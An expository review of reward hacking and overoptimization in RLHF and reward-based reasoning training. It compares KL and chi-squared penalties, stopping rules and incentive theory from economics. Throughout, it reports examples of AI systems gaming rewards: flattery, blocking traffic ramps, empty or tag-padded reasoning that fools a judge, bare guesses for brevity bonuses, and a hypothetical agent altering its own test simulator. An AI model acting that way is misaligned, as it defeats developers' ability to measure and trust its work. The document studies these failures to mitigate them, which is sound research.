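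Other work also disagrees with the 2022 finding. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance but requires more training steps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the penalty with a method that estimates which responses resemble the reward model's training data. The KL penalty failed at shorter distances, presumably because some nearby responses are unfamiliar to the reward model and some distant ones are familiar.

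### How much divergence the data can support

More comparisons should make it safe to optimize further, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of its reference, trained on $M$ comparisons, can then gain at most

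$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The square root comes from the thin upper tail of a normal distribution. The best of $n$ random draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, and choosing it moves the policy by roughly $\ln n$ nats. A policy 2 nats away can therefore be at most 2 standard deviations better than its reference, however good the reward model is. Data impose a similar limit, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and can't identify anything better than the best relevant one among them.

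Once $K$ is well past $\ln(pM)$, further divergence brings no gain. Doubling the number of comparisons supports only about 0.7 nats more divergence, and multiplying it by 500 supports about 6.2 nats more.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and a number of comparisons, $M$, between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the highest achievable gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A fit to $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels were noisy, so the exact form remains uncertain. Growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted much worse. Under either logarithmic form, a developer would need to buy an enormous number of comparisons to make a weak penalty safe.

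This theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it turns into a loss. In the model, optimizing a proxy that makes the best use of its data never lowers true reward, and excess divergence brings no further gain.

### Why true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and true rewards are two directions in the same space, with an angle $\theta$ between them. This angle resembles Baker's angle between a measure and true value, except that the rising cost of effort limits Baker's agent, while the faces of the solid limit the policy.

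Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, and true reward rises too as long as $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees. Eventually some action becomes as frequent or as rare as it can be. The policy has then reached a face and has to turn and move along it. Each turn takes the policy further from the proxy's direction, and after one of them true reward may start to fall.

Suppose a chatbot gets two kinds of question equally often. It flatters the user in a share $x$ of its answers to the first kind, and cites a good source in a share $y$ of its answers to the second. The proxy reward is $x + 2y$ and the true reward is $-x + 2y$, so the angle $\theta$ between them is about 53 degrees. Both shares start at one half. The steepest path raises $y$ twice as fast as $x$ until every answer of the second kind cites a source, at $x = 0.75$ and $y = 1$. By then the true reward has risen from 0.5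 to 1.25. After that, only more flattery can raise the proxy, so training pushes $x$ up to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

A developer who doesn't know the true reward, but knows that it lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, can still find a safe place to stop. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the proxy's arrow and the direction in which the policy is currently moving. The least favourable true reward lies at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the policy's movement, and it starts to fall when this exceeds 90 degrees. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

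$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, as a fraction of the greatest possible rate. A developer can estimate it without knowing the true reward. For the chatbot, it is 1 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second. Since 0.45 is below $\sin\theta$, which is 0.8, training stops at the turn, the best point on its path.

But the rule has to allow for every true reward within the angle. Suppose the chatbot's users actually like flattery and the true reward is $x + \tfrac12 y$, only 37 degrees from the proxy. A developer who still assumes 53 degrees stops at the same turn, with a true reward of 1.25. Continuing would have given 1.5, so stopping early loses a third of the possible gain.

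Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in various proportions. Training on the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on the mixtures they chose, so it is weak evidence of how often language models will have the problem. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the kind and size of world. The losses were smaller when $\theta$ was small.

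This is a large sacrifice to avoid a fall that occurred in about a fifth of the experiments, and they recommend the method mainly where avoiding the fall is essential. The method also needs a trustworthy bound on $\theta$. If the real angle is larger than the bound, the policy may do as badly as one trained with no stopping rule. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments, which would be expensive but would require far fewer judgments than training does.

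The policy with the best worst case may not lie on the training path. To find it, a developer can maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure at right angles to the proxy's arrow. If the arrow has length 1, the right strength for this penalty is $\tan\theta$, which increases with how wrong the proxy could be, from 1 at 45 degrees to about 1.7 at 60.

### A penalty set by correlation

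The angle between two complete reward functions is hard to estimate, and it gives weight to outputs that no sensible policy would produce. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from the correlation between proxy and true objective in ordinary behaviour, which designers are more likely to know because it is usually why they picked the proxy. They call a proxy useful if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than the reference policy's.

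One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars try to shorten everyone's journeys. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in normal traffic. But when the cars were trained on average speed without restraint, they blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

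Let $G$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \pi(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence is another measure of how far the policy has moved. The strongest guarantee comes from maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The penalty is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy and grows stronger as the correlation $r$ weakens.

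A correlation is the cosine of an angle when each output is weighted by how often the reference policy produces it. With $r = \cos\theta$ and $G/\sqrt{\chi^2} = \cos\varphi$, the guaranteed gain is positive exactly when $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. The stopping rule uses the same test for whether a change of policy is safe, although it measures the angles differently.

### Chi-squared against KL

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, while $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself, so $\chi^2$ rises much faster when a rare output becomes common. In the earlier example with ordinary answers, good answers and rare exploits, the quantilizer that kept the top 10.1 percent and a KL-penalized policy that did harm both had a KL divergence of 2.29 nats from the reference, but the quantilizer's $\chi^2$ divergence was about 9 and the harmful policy's was about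 70.

In that example the correlation $r$ is about 0.77. At the strength the theory recommends, the $\chi^2$ penalty gives a true value of about 0.85, compared with 0.28 for the best KL penalty and 0.94 for the quantilizer. But $r$ is below 1 only because of the exploits, so a tester who missed them would estimate $r = 1$, set the penalty to zero and get a policy that always exploits. The $\chi^2$ penalty keeps rare outputs rare better than KL does, but the designer has to suspect that those outputs are a problem.

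*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a policy trained with a KL penalty can still earn very high proxy reward without any gain in true reward if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not rare enough for the penalty to prevent this.

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose applying the penalty to the situations a policy reaches, not just the actions it chooses. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each dose stayed close to the reference in its actions but let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The two versions of the penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response, but differ for an agent that takes many steps.

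Their experiments compared the usual KL penalty on actions with a $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions together. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, so $-1.15$ beats $-1.33$.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
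| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Training without a penalty was disastrous in every task. The KL penalty on actions prevented this each time, but in the insulin and pandemic tasks it did no better than keeping the reference policy unchanged. Penalizing the situations reached made the biggest difference, more than the choice between $\chi^2$ and KL. A KL penalty on situations scored best in the pandemic task, at −10.24, and for the chatbot the advantage of $\chi^2$ over KL was smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

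These results show how well each penalty can work at a well-chosen strength. The researchers picked the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a real developer can't observe.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point this out in a follow-up that trains the policy for the worst case. Their policy maximizes the lowest true reward that is consistent with a correlation of $r$. In the notation above, they prove that the gain in true reward is at least

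$$r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

This bound crosses zero at the same point as the earlier one, so the same policies count as safe under both, but it gives a sharper estimate of a policy's minimum true value. For the quantilizer in the three-answer example, the 2024 bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.57 and the 2026 bound at least 0.81, while the actual value is 0.94. Subtracting $G^2$ avoids penalizing the policy for movement that the proxy reward itself justifies.

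In experiments on the same five tasks, the new policies had better worst-case reward than the 2024 method and were competitive on true reward. The worst-case result is to be expected, since the new policies were trained for the worst case. A fairer test evaluated the fixed policies on 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the worst-case policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Some of the advantage came from fixing a practical problem in the 2024 method, which relies on a second network to estimate how far the policy has moved. Liu and colleagues found that this network had received too little training to detect when a policy entered unfamiliar situations.

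They still had to choose $r$. They tried several values for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This method doesn't use the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$. If a designer sets this correlation too high, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Answers that a program can check

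From 2025, developers training reasoning models had a reason to drop the penalty. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, so training no longer needs a learned reward model that is easy to fool.

*DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system, argues for dropping the KL penalty. When the aim is to fit a chatbot's behaviour to people's preferences, the policy should stay close to the initial model. But a model that learns to reason at length will move far from where it started, so the report calls the restriction unnecessary. The system gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Its developers chose this rule because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking.

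According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and OLMo also left the penalty out, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made this kind of training popular, used an algorithm with a KL penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training on questions about video easily collapsed without a penalty, and a $\beta$ as small as 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

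A penalty that weak can stabilize training, but it is unlikely to stop a model from exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the same project, the model learned to submit an empty reasoning section in the correct format, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it padded its answers with extra formatting tags.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" against a bad proxy. The penalty should be less useful when an accurate check can replace the proxy.

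There is still a theoretical reason to keep a small penalty. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, many policies earn the maximum reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that a KL penalty selects one of them. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the answers that pass.

This matters if some wrong answers pass. With the three-answer example's proportions of 10 percent honest solutions and 0.1 percent cheats, the policy that the penalty selects would cheat in about 1 percent of its answers, like the quantilizer. Without the penalty, every mixture of honest and cheating answers gets the same reward, so nothing corrects a drift towards cheating during training. The penalty protects least on hard problems, because if honest solutions are as rare as cheats, half of the selected policy's answers will be cheats.

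The best evidence on when the penalty helps comes from an experiment by Ackermann and colleagues that changed only how answers were checked. They trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems. In some runs a fixed rule checked the answer and its format, and in others another language model, given the correct solution, judged the answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model really solved.

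| Checked by | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty slowed the smaller model's learning and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the language-model judge, the larger model collapsed without a penalty, and the KL penalty prevented this. In runs without the penalty, the researchers saw answers full of stray brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge. So the case for dropping the penalty holds for exact checks but not for every reward that developers call verifiable. These models are very small by 2026 standards. A larger judge would be harder to fool, though a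 larger policy might also be better at fooling it.

Exact checks can also fail when developers combine them with other rewards. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on a correctness check plus a bonus, such as one for short answers or fast programs. Many models stopped solving problems and instead gave bare guesses to earn the brevity bonus, or wrote programs that exited at once to earn the speed bonus.

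This can happen even when neither reward is faulty. Suppose a model that works through a problem is right 60 percent of the time but writes too much to earn the brevity bonus. A bare guess always earns the bonus but is almost never right. If correctness and brevity are each worth 1, guessing earns about 1 on average and working earns 0.6. Cutting the bonus to 0.5 makes working the better choice on this problem, but not on one the model solves only 40 percent of the time. This may be why Li and colleagues found that a smaller bonus delayed the collapse without preventing it, and that a bonus size that was safe for one model failed for another.

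Their remedy is to give the bonus only when the answer is also correct. When a model with 4 billion parameters was trained on the sum of the two rewards, it had a 22 percent chance of getting at least one of four attempts right. Making the bonus conditional raised this to 58 percent, and the answers were 44 percent shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

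## 2018 to 2026: weak pay and KL penalties compared term by term

Since 2018, a few AI researchers have applied the economics of flawed measures to reward functions. They find that paying people based on a measure and training AI on a reward cause similar problems. That leaves open whether weakening a bonus and strengthening a KL penalty are the same remedy.

### Paying less for what is easy to measure

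*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), the earliest of these papers, argues that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. They point out that nobody can think of every situation in advance, and that some of what matters is too hard to describe or check. OpenAI, for example, rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat spun around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect reward functions to be wrong and plan for it.

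"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018) draws on Holmström and Milgrom, and on Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, to advise rewarding a measurable task less than one could, or not at all, when other important tasks are hard to measure. Its example is a self-driving car. Speed is easy to reward, but making room for other drivers is not, so a designer may need to reduce the reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperation can have its full effect.

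A designer who follows this advice also needs a second term in the objective, because a small reward is weak only in comparison with something else. A car trained only to maximize speed drives the same way whether the reward is 1 or 0.01 per kilometre an hour, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. A paid worker always weighs pay against effort, because effort is tiring, but the car's designer has to add another reward, as in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, or a penalty such as KL divergence.

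They also describe a safeguard that workers have and AI systems may lack. Suppose a contract pays a mover for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover walks around it because law, custom and the mover's reputation cover what the contract omits. A robot with the same reward would knock the vase over. A KL penalty could partly replace this safeguard if the reference policy learned from people who walk around vases, but only in situations like those it learned from.

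### A feed with four qualities

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes that a person values, where limited resources prevent anyone from increasing them all indefinitely. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because any resource still spent on it could raise the proxy instead. The main theorem applies when any big enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. In that case, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

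Their example is a system that ranks posts on a social network. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

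This is Holmström and Milgrom's competition between tasks, with users' attention in place of a teacher's hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Kerr's 1975 article but not Holmström and Milgrom, and nothing in their model corresponds to the strength of an incentive. The outcome depends on how long the robot runs, so the model applies better to early stopping than to pay.

They propose other remedies. One is to hold the missing attributes constant, which removes the problem but requires a robot that can protect things nobody has told it about. Another is to keep changing the proxy so that it covers the attributes that currently bring the most welfare per unit of resource, with the person revising it before the ranking changes. In the feed, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start but stop being so at 5. Revising the proxy works only if the robot moves slowly enough for people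 to react and doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once and keep the feed as it was, much as a fixed wage is the safe choice when a contractor would abandon quality for any bonus.

### Does one score cover only one quality?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build directly on Holmström and Milgrom. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among $N$ qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. The principal values quality $i$ at $w_i$, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of the qualities, with reward weights $r_i$. The agent behaves as if its weights were

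$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of its behaviour that comes from the evaluation, and the rest comes from having absorbed what the principal wants. Their distortion index is $D_i = \tilde w_i/w_i$. Every quality outside the evaluation has the lowest index, $1-\lambda$, and with equal production functions it gets less effort than it should.

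Developers can usually inspect a reward model more closely than employers can inspect a performance measure, so Wang and Huang suggest calculating the index before release. They would get $r_i$ from the reward model's gradients or from experiments that vary the output, and $w_i$ from experts. The index should then predict flattery, for instance, if the reward model gives more weight to pleasing the user than the principal does. The idea is useful, but a reward model takes in text, not a list of qualities, so someone still has to write pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy.

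Because the budget is fixed, whether a covered quality gets too much effort depends on the other qualities' indices as well as its own. Wang and Huang are therefore wrong to state that it gets too much whenever $D_i$ is above 1. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, output grows with the square root of effort, and the indices are 1.1, 2 and 0.5. Effort is then proportional to the square of the index, and the quality with an index of 1.1 gets 22 percent of the effort instead of the ideal third.

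Wang and Huang's boldest claim is that as an agent gains tools, evaluation covers a shrinking share of the qualities that matter. With $T$ tools, there are up to $T(T-1)/2$ pairs that might interact, and each interaction adds a quality to check. Ten tools could mean 55 qualities and a hundred tools 5,050. If a developer can evaluate five qualities per tool, coverage falls from 91 percent with ten tools to 10 percent with a hundred. Wang and Huang argue that having one judge score the whole result wouldn't solve this, because a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback ($K = 1$), however complicated the judge is.

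That answer confuses information with incentives. A single score can't show which quality of a particular response was poor. But if ten qualities matter equally and the score is their sum, an agent that maximizes the score will divide its effort just as the principal wants. Baker's perfectly aligned measure was also a single number. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent responds to a single weighted sum that covers $K$ qualities, so by their definition a scalar reward can have any $K$ up to $N$. Whether real judges notice how tools interact is a separate question that an experiment could answer. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates.

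They also conclude that distortion grows without limit as coverage falls. Their proof relies on distortion increasing with the share of qualities left out, but their first proposition doesn't establish this. The next table applies the model to 100 equally valuable qualities, with $\lambda = 0.9$ and square-root returns to effort. In the middle column, each covered quality has a reward weight of 1, its true value. In the last column, the weights add up to 100, so each weight grows as coverage falls.

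| Qualities covered | Share of ideal value, weight of 1 each | Share of ideal value, total weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 77% | 74% |
| 10 | 58% | 35% |
| 1 | 77% | 11% |
| 0 | 100% | – |

If the weight on each quality stays constant, distortion is worst at about 10 percent coverage and shrinks as coverage falls further, because a few modest rewards can't divert much effort from a hundred tasks. With no evaluation, the agent does ideal work because only the absorbed objective is left. This case corresponds to a fixed wage and depends on the same generous assumption about what the agent does without a bonus. Distortion grows as Wang and Huang describe only if the reward concentrates on whatever the evaluation still covers. Their model therefore supports weak incentives more strongly than they suggest.

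The model contains no KL penalty or reference policy. A smaller $\lambda$ pulls the agent towards what the principal truly wants, whereas a larger KL coefficient $\beta$ pulls a policy towards its starting point, which may be mediocre. The model therefore doesn't show how strong a KL penalty should be.

### A case where the two are the same

A pay rate and a KL penalty lead to the same behaviour in one simple case. The derivation below is our own and uses only the formula for the best penalized policy and standard facts about normal distributions.

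Describe each output by a list of numbers $x$, such as how accurate it is and how flattering. Under the reference policy the numbers are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, which one writes as $N(0, I)$. Let the proxy reward be $g\cdot x$, so $g$ lists how much each feature counts. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is then

$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; e^{-\frac12|x|^2}\,e^{g\cdot x/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac12|x - g/\beta|^2}$$

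This is the normal distribution $N(g/\beta, I)$. Training has moved the average output from 0 to $g/\beta$ and left the spread alone. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{|g|^2}{2\beta^2}$$

Baker's agent earns $b$ per unit of the measure $g\cdot a$, and effort $a$ costs the agent $\tfrac12|a|^2$, so the agent chooses $a = bg$. If $b = 1/\beta$, the agent's effort equals the policy's average output, and the cost of the effort equals the KL divergence. A pay rate of one half corresponds to $\beta = 2$, and a fixed wage ($b = 0$) corresponds to an infinite $\beta$.

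The match also holds when tasks compete. If the features have mean $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ under the reference policy, the penalized policy's mean is $\mu_0 + \Sigma g/\beta$. A worker paid at $b = 1/\beta$ makes the same choice if $\mu_0$ is what they would do for a fixed wage and $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the matrix $[C_{ij}]$, which shows how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of another. Two tasks that compete for a teacher's time correspond to two features that rarely occur together in the reference policy's outputs.

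The earlier teacher example fits this form. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the teacher does 0.67 of each task for a fixed wage, and a rate of 0.5 on the tested task raises that task to 1.33 and lowers the other to 0.33. The same averages arise for a policy with two features that each have a reference mean of 0.67 and a variance of 1.33, with a correlation of −0.5 between them. If the proxy counts only the first feature and $\beta = 2$, optimizing it moves the averages to 1.33 and 0.33. Similarly, if a model's more concise answers tend to be less complete, rewarding concision will make its answers less complete, even though completeness is not part of the reward.

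### Who bears the cost

The behaviour is the same in this case, but the best incentive strength usually differs. The district ends up compensating a teacher for effort through the salary. A KL penalty is a number that the developer subtracts during training, so nobody has to compensate the model for moving away from its reference policy.

Let the true value be $f\cdot x$. A policy trained with penalty strength $\beta$ then gains $f\cdot g/\beta$ over its reference. If $f\cdot g$ is positive, this gain keeps growing as $\beta$ falls, so the best penalty is none, however distorted the proxy is. If $f\cdot g$ is negative, any training on the proxy lowers the true value. A linear true value therefore never gives a reason to choose an intermediate penalty.

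An intermediate penalty can be best if moving away from the reference policy does harm that grows with distance. A slightly more cheerful answer may be as clear as before, while an extremely cheerful one is unreadable. Subtract $\tfrac{k}{2}|x|^2$ from the true value, where $k$ sets how fast the harm grows. The gain over the reference becomes

$$\frac{f\cdot g}{\beta} - \frac{k|g|^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\beta^*} = \frac{f\cdot g}{k\,|g|^2}$$

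At $k = 1$ this is Baker's pay rate for a measure without noise, with the harm done by distance in place of the agent's effort.

The next table uses the drilling example, $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$. For a model, the worthless second feature might be a confident tone.

| $b$ or $1/\beta$ | Effort cost or KL (nats) | Surplus of district and teacher | Policy's gain, $k = 0$ | Policy's gain, $k = 0.25$ |
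|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | −12 | 4 | 0 |

A developer who copied the district's best rate of 0.5 would get less than half of the available gain when $k = 0.25$. Choosing $\beta$ requires knowing how quickly outputs get worse with distance, which the economists' formulas don't provide.

The last column has the same shape as a curve that Gao and colleagues measured. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$, the gain equals $d(\sqrt2\,|f|\cos\theta - k\,d)$. This is their formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the proxy's alignment with the true objective determines the early improvement and $k$ determines the later damage. The resemblance is suggestive, but many other mechanisms produce a curve that rises and then falls, and Gao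 and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in the reward model, not to harm from distance itself.

Economists have also studied agents whose effort cost is a divergence between distributions. According to Krähmer's *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (2025), Benjamin Hébert used such a cost in a 2018 article about an entrepreneur who raises money from an investor and then chooses how the project's returns are distributed. KL divergence is one of the cases the article covers. Suppose a project would succeed half the time by default, each nat of KL divergence costs the entrepreneur $c$, and the entrepreneur keeps $2.2c$ more after a success than after a failure. The entrepreneur will then raise the chance of success to 90 percent, just as a reward advantage of $2.2\beta$ makes a model flatter 90 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.37 nats in both cases.

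So the shared mathematics isn't limited to normal distributions. The two settings still differ in who bears the cost, because the entrepreneur does real work worth $0.37c$. In *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, Hebert (2018) therefore looks for the security that minimizes the welfare lost to lax effort and excessive risk, and finds that it is debt. A developer has no reason to count KL divergence as a loss of welfare unless it stands for some other harm. Krähmer assumes instead that a better distribution of returns always costs more than a worse one. That assumption is natural for effort but doesn't fit a KL penalty, which also grows when a policy gets worse.

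### When a weaker penalty starts to do harm

A more general rule holds for any reference policy, proxy $r$ and true value $V$, so long as the averages are finite. Write $b = 1/\beta$ and let $\pi_b$ be the best policy at that strength. Differentiating the formula for $\pi_b$ gives

$$\frac{d}{db}\,E_{\pi_b}[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_b}(V, r)$$

The left side is the change in average true value as the penalty weakens, and the right side is the covariance between true value and proxy among the current policy's outputs. Weakening the penalty helps as long as the current policy's higher-scoring outputs are also better on average, and starts to do harm when they no longer are. In the earlier example with ordinary answers, good answers and exploits, the covariance reaches zero at a $\beta$ of about 0.52, where the true value peaked.

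A developer could use this rule by asking people to rate a sample of the current policy's outputs and comparing their ratings with the proxy's scores. The 2008 test for distorted performance measures used a similar idea. The comparison is harder when the worst outputs are rare. At $\beta = 1$ in the three-answer example, exploits make up 0.6 percent of answers, so a sample of 100 would more often than not contain none.

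At $b = 0$ the rule depends only on the reference policy. If proxy and true value are positively correlated under that policy, a little optimization is always better than none. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their paper includes an explicit KL penalty, but it cites Holmström and Milgrom only as related work and doesn't derive the penalty from the economics. Their default is a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. If some of these policies are sometimes better than others, there is a proxy with very little information about the true reward that improves on the default when optimized at some positive strength, which the theorem doesn't specify.

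At full strength, by contrast, a very capable agent in their model that maximizes a fixed proxy does worse than the default unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. Suppose optimizing an arbitrary goal would be worth about 0.01, anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and even a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome with probability at most one in a million. Their bound then requires the proxy to contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward. An agent that runs an electricity grid, for example, might reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code.

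The bound assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the information required would still be very large. But they still treat outcomes in different groups as unrelated, so a reward model that learned general principles could need far less information than the bound implies.

Goldilocks' law seems to contradict Holmström and Milgrom's home-remodelling result, in which even the smallest bonus did harm. The results differ because the contractor could switch from quality to speed without extra effort, whereas a KL penalty applies to every change from the reference policy, so the policy moves gradually as the penalty weakens. In the normal example, the contractor would correspond to a reference policy that already varies without limit between fast, careless work and slow, careful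 work. No real model varies that much, so a developer has less reason than the homeowner to fear a very weak incentive.

### Matches and mismatches

| In pay | In training | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rate $b$ | $1/\beta$ | Same behaviour in the normal example |
| Cost of effort | KL penalty | Same formula there, but only effort is a real cost |
| Tasks that compete for time | Features that rarely go together in the reference policy | Same formula there |
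| Distorted measure | Misaligned proxy | Close |
| Fixed wage | Reference policy | Close, because both need a good default |
| Noise borne by a cautious worker | Fresh noise in the reward | None |
| Capped or temporary bonus | Early stopping | Loose |
| Random choice among high scorers | Quantilizer | Close, but this is a way of hiring, not of paying |
| Salary and rents | – | None |

**Defaults.** A fixed wage works if people do useful work without a bonus, and a strong KL penalty works if the reference policy already behaves well. The developer has an advantage over the employer because it can test the reference policy on thousands of prompts before deciding how far to trust it. Marklund and colleagues use a much poorer default, which they compare to a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network. The robot would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless.

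**Noise.** Luck weakens the best pay rate because workers dislike risk. If a reward varies at random each time the same output earns it, training may need more samples, but the best penalized policy depends only on the average reward and stays the same. A reward model's fixed errors do matter, since training can exploit them. Write the proxy as $g = f + e$, where the error $e$ is at right angles to $f$. With $k = 1$,

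$$\frac{1}{\beta^*} = \frac{|f|^2}{|f|^2 + |e|^2}$$

This has the same form as the one-task pay rate $1/(1 + r\sigma^2)$, though nobody here is averse to risk. If the error is as large as the signal, the best value is one half, and halving $|e|^2$ raises it to two thirds, as halving the variance of a test score did for the teacher's pay. Averaging two reward models trained on separate sets of comparisons would halve the part of $|e|^2$ that comes from chance. So this part of the error does harm in the same way as distortion, but averaging reduces it, as it reduces noise. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that both models share, such as scoring long answers too highly because the people who made the comparisons preferred them.

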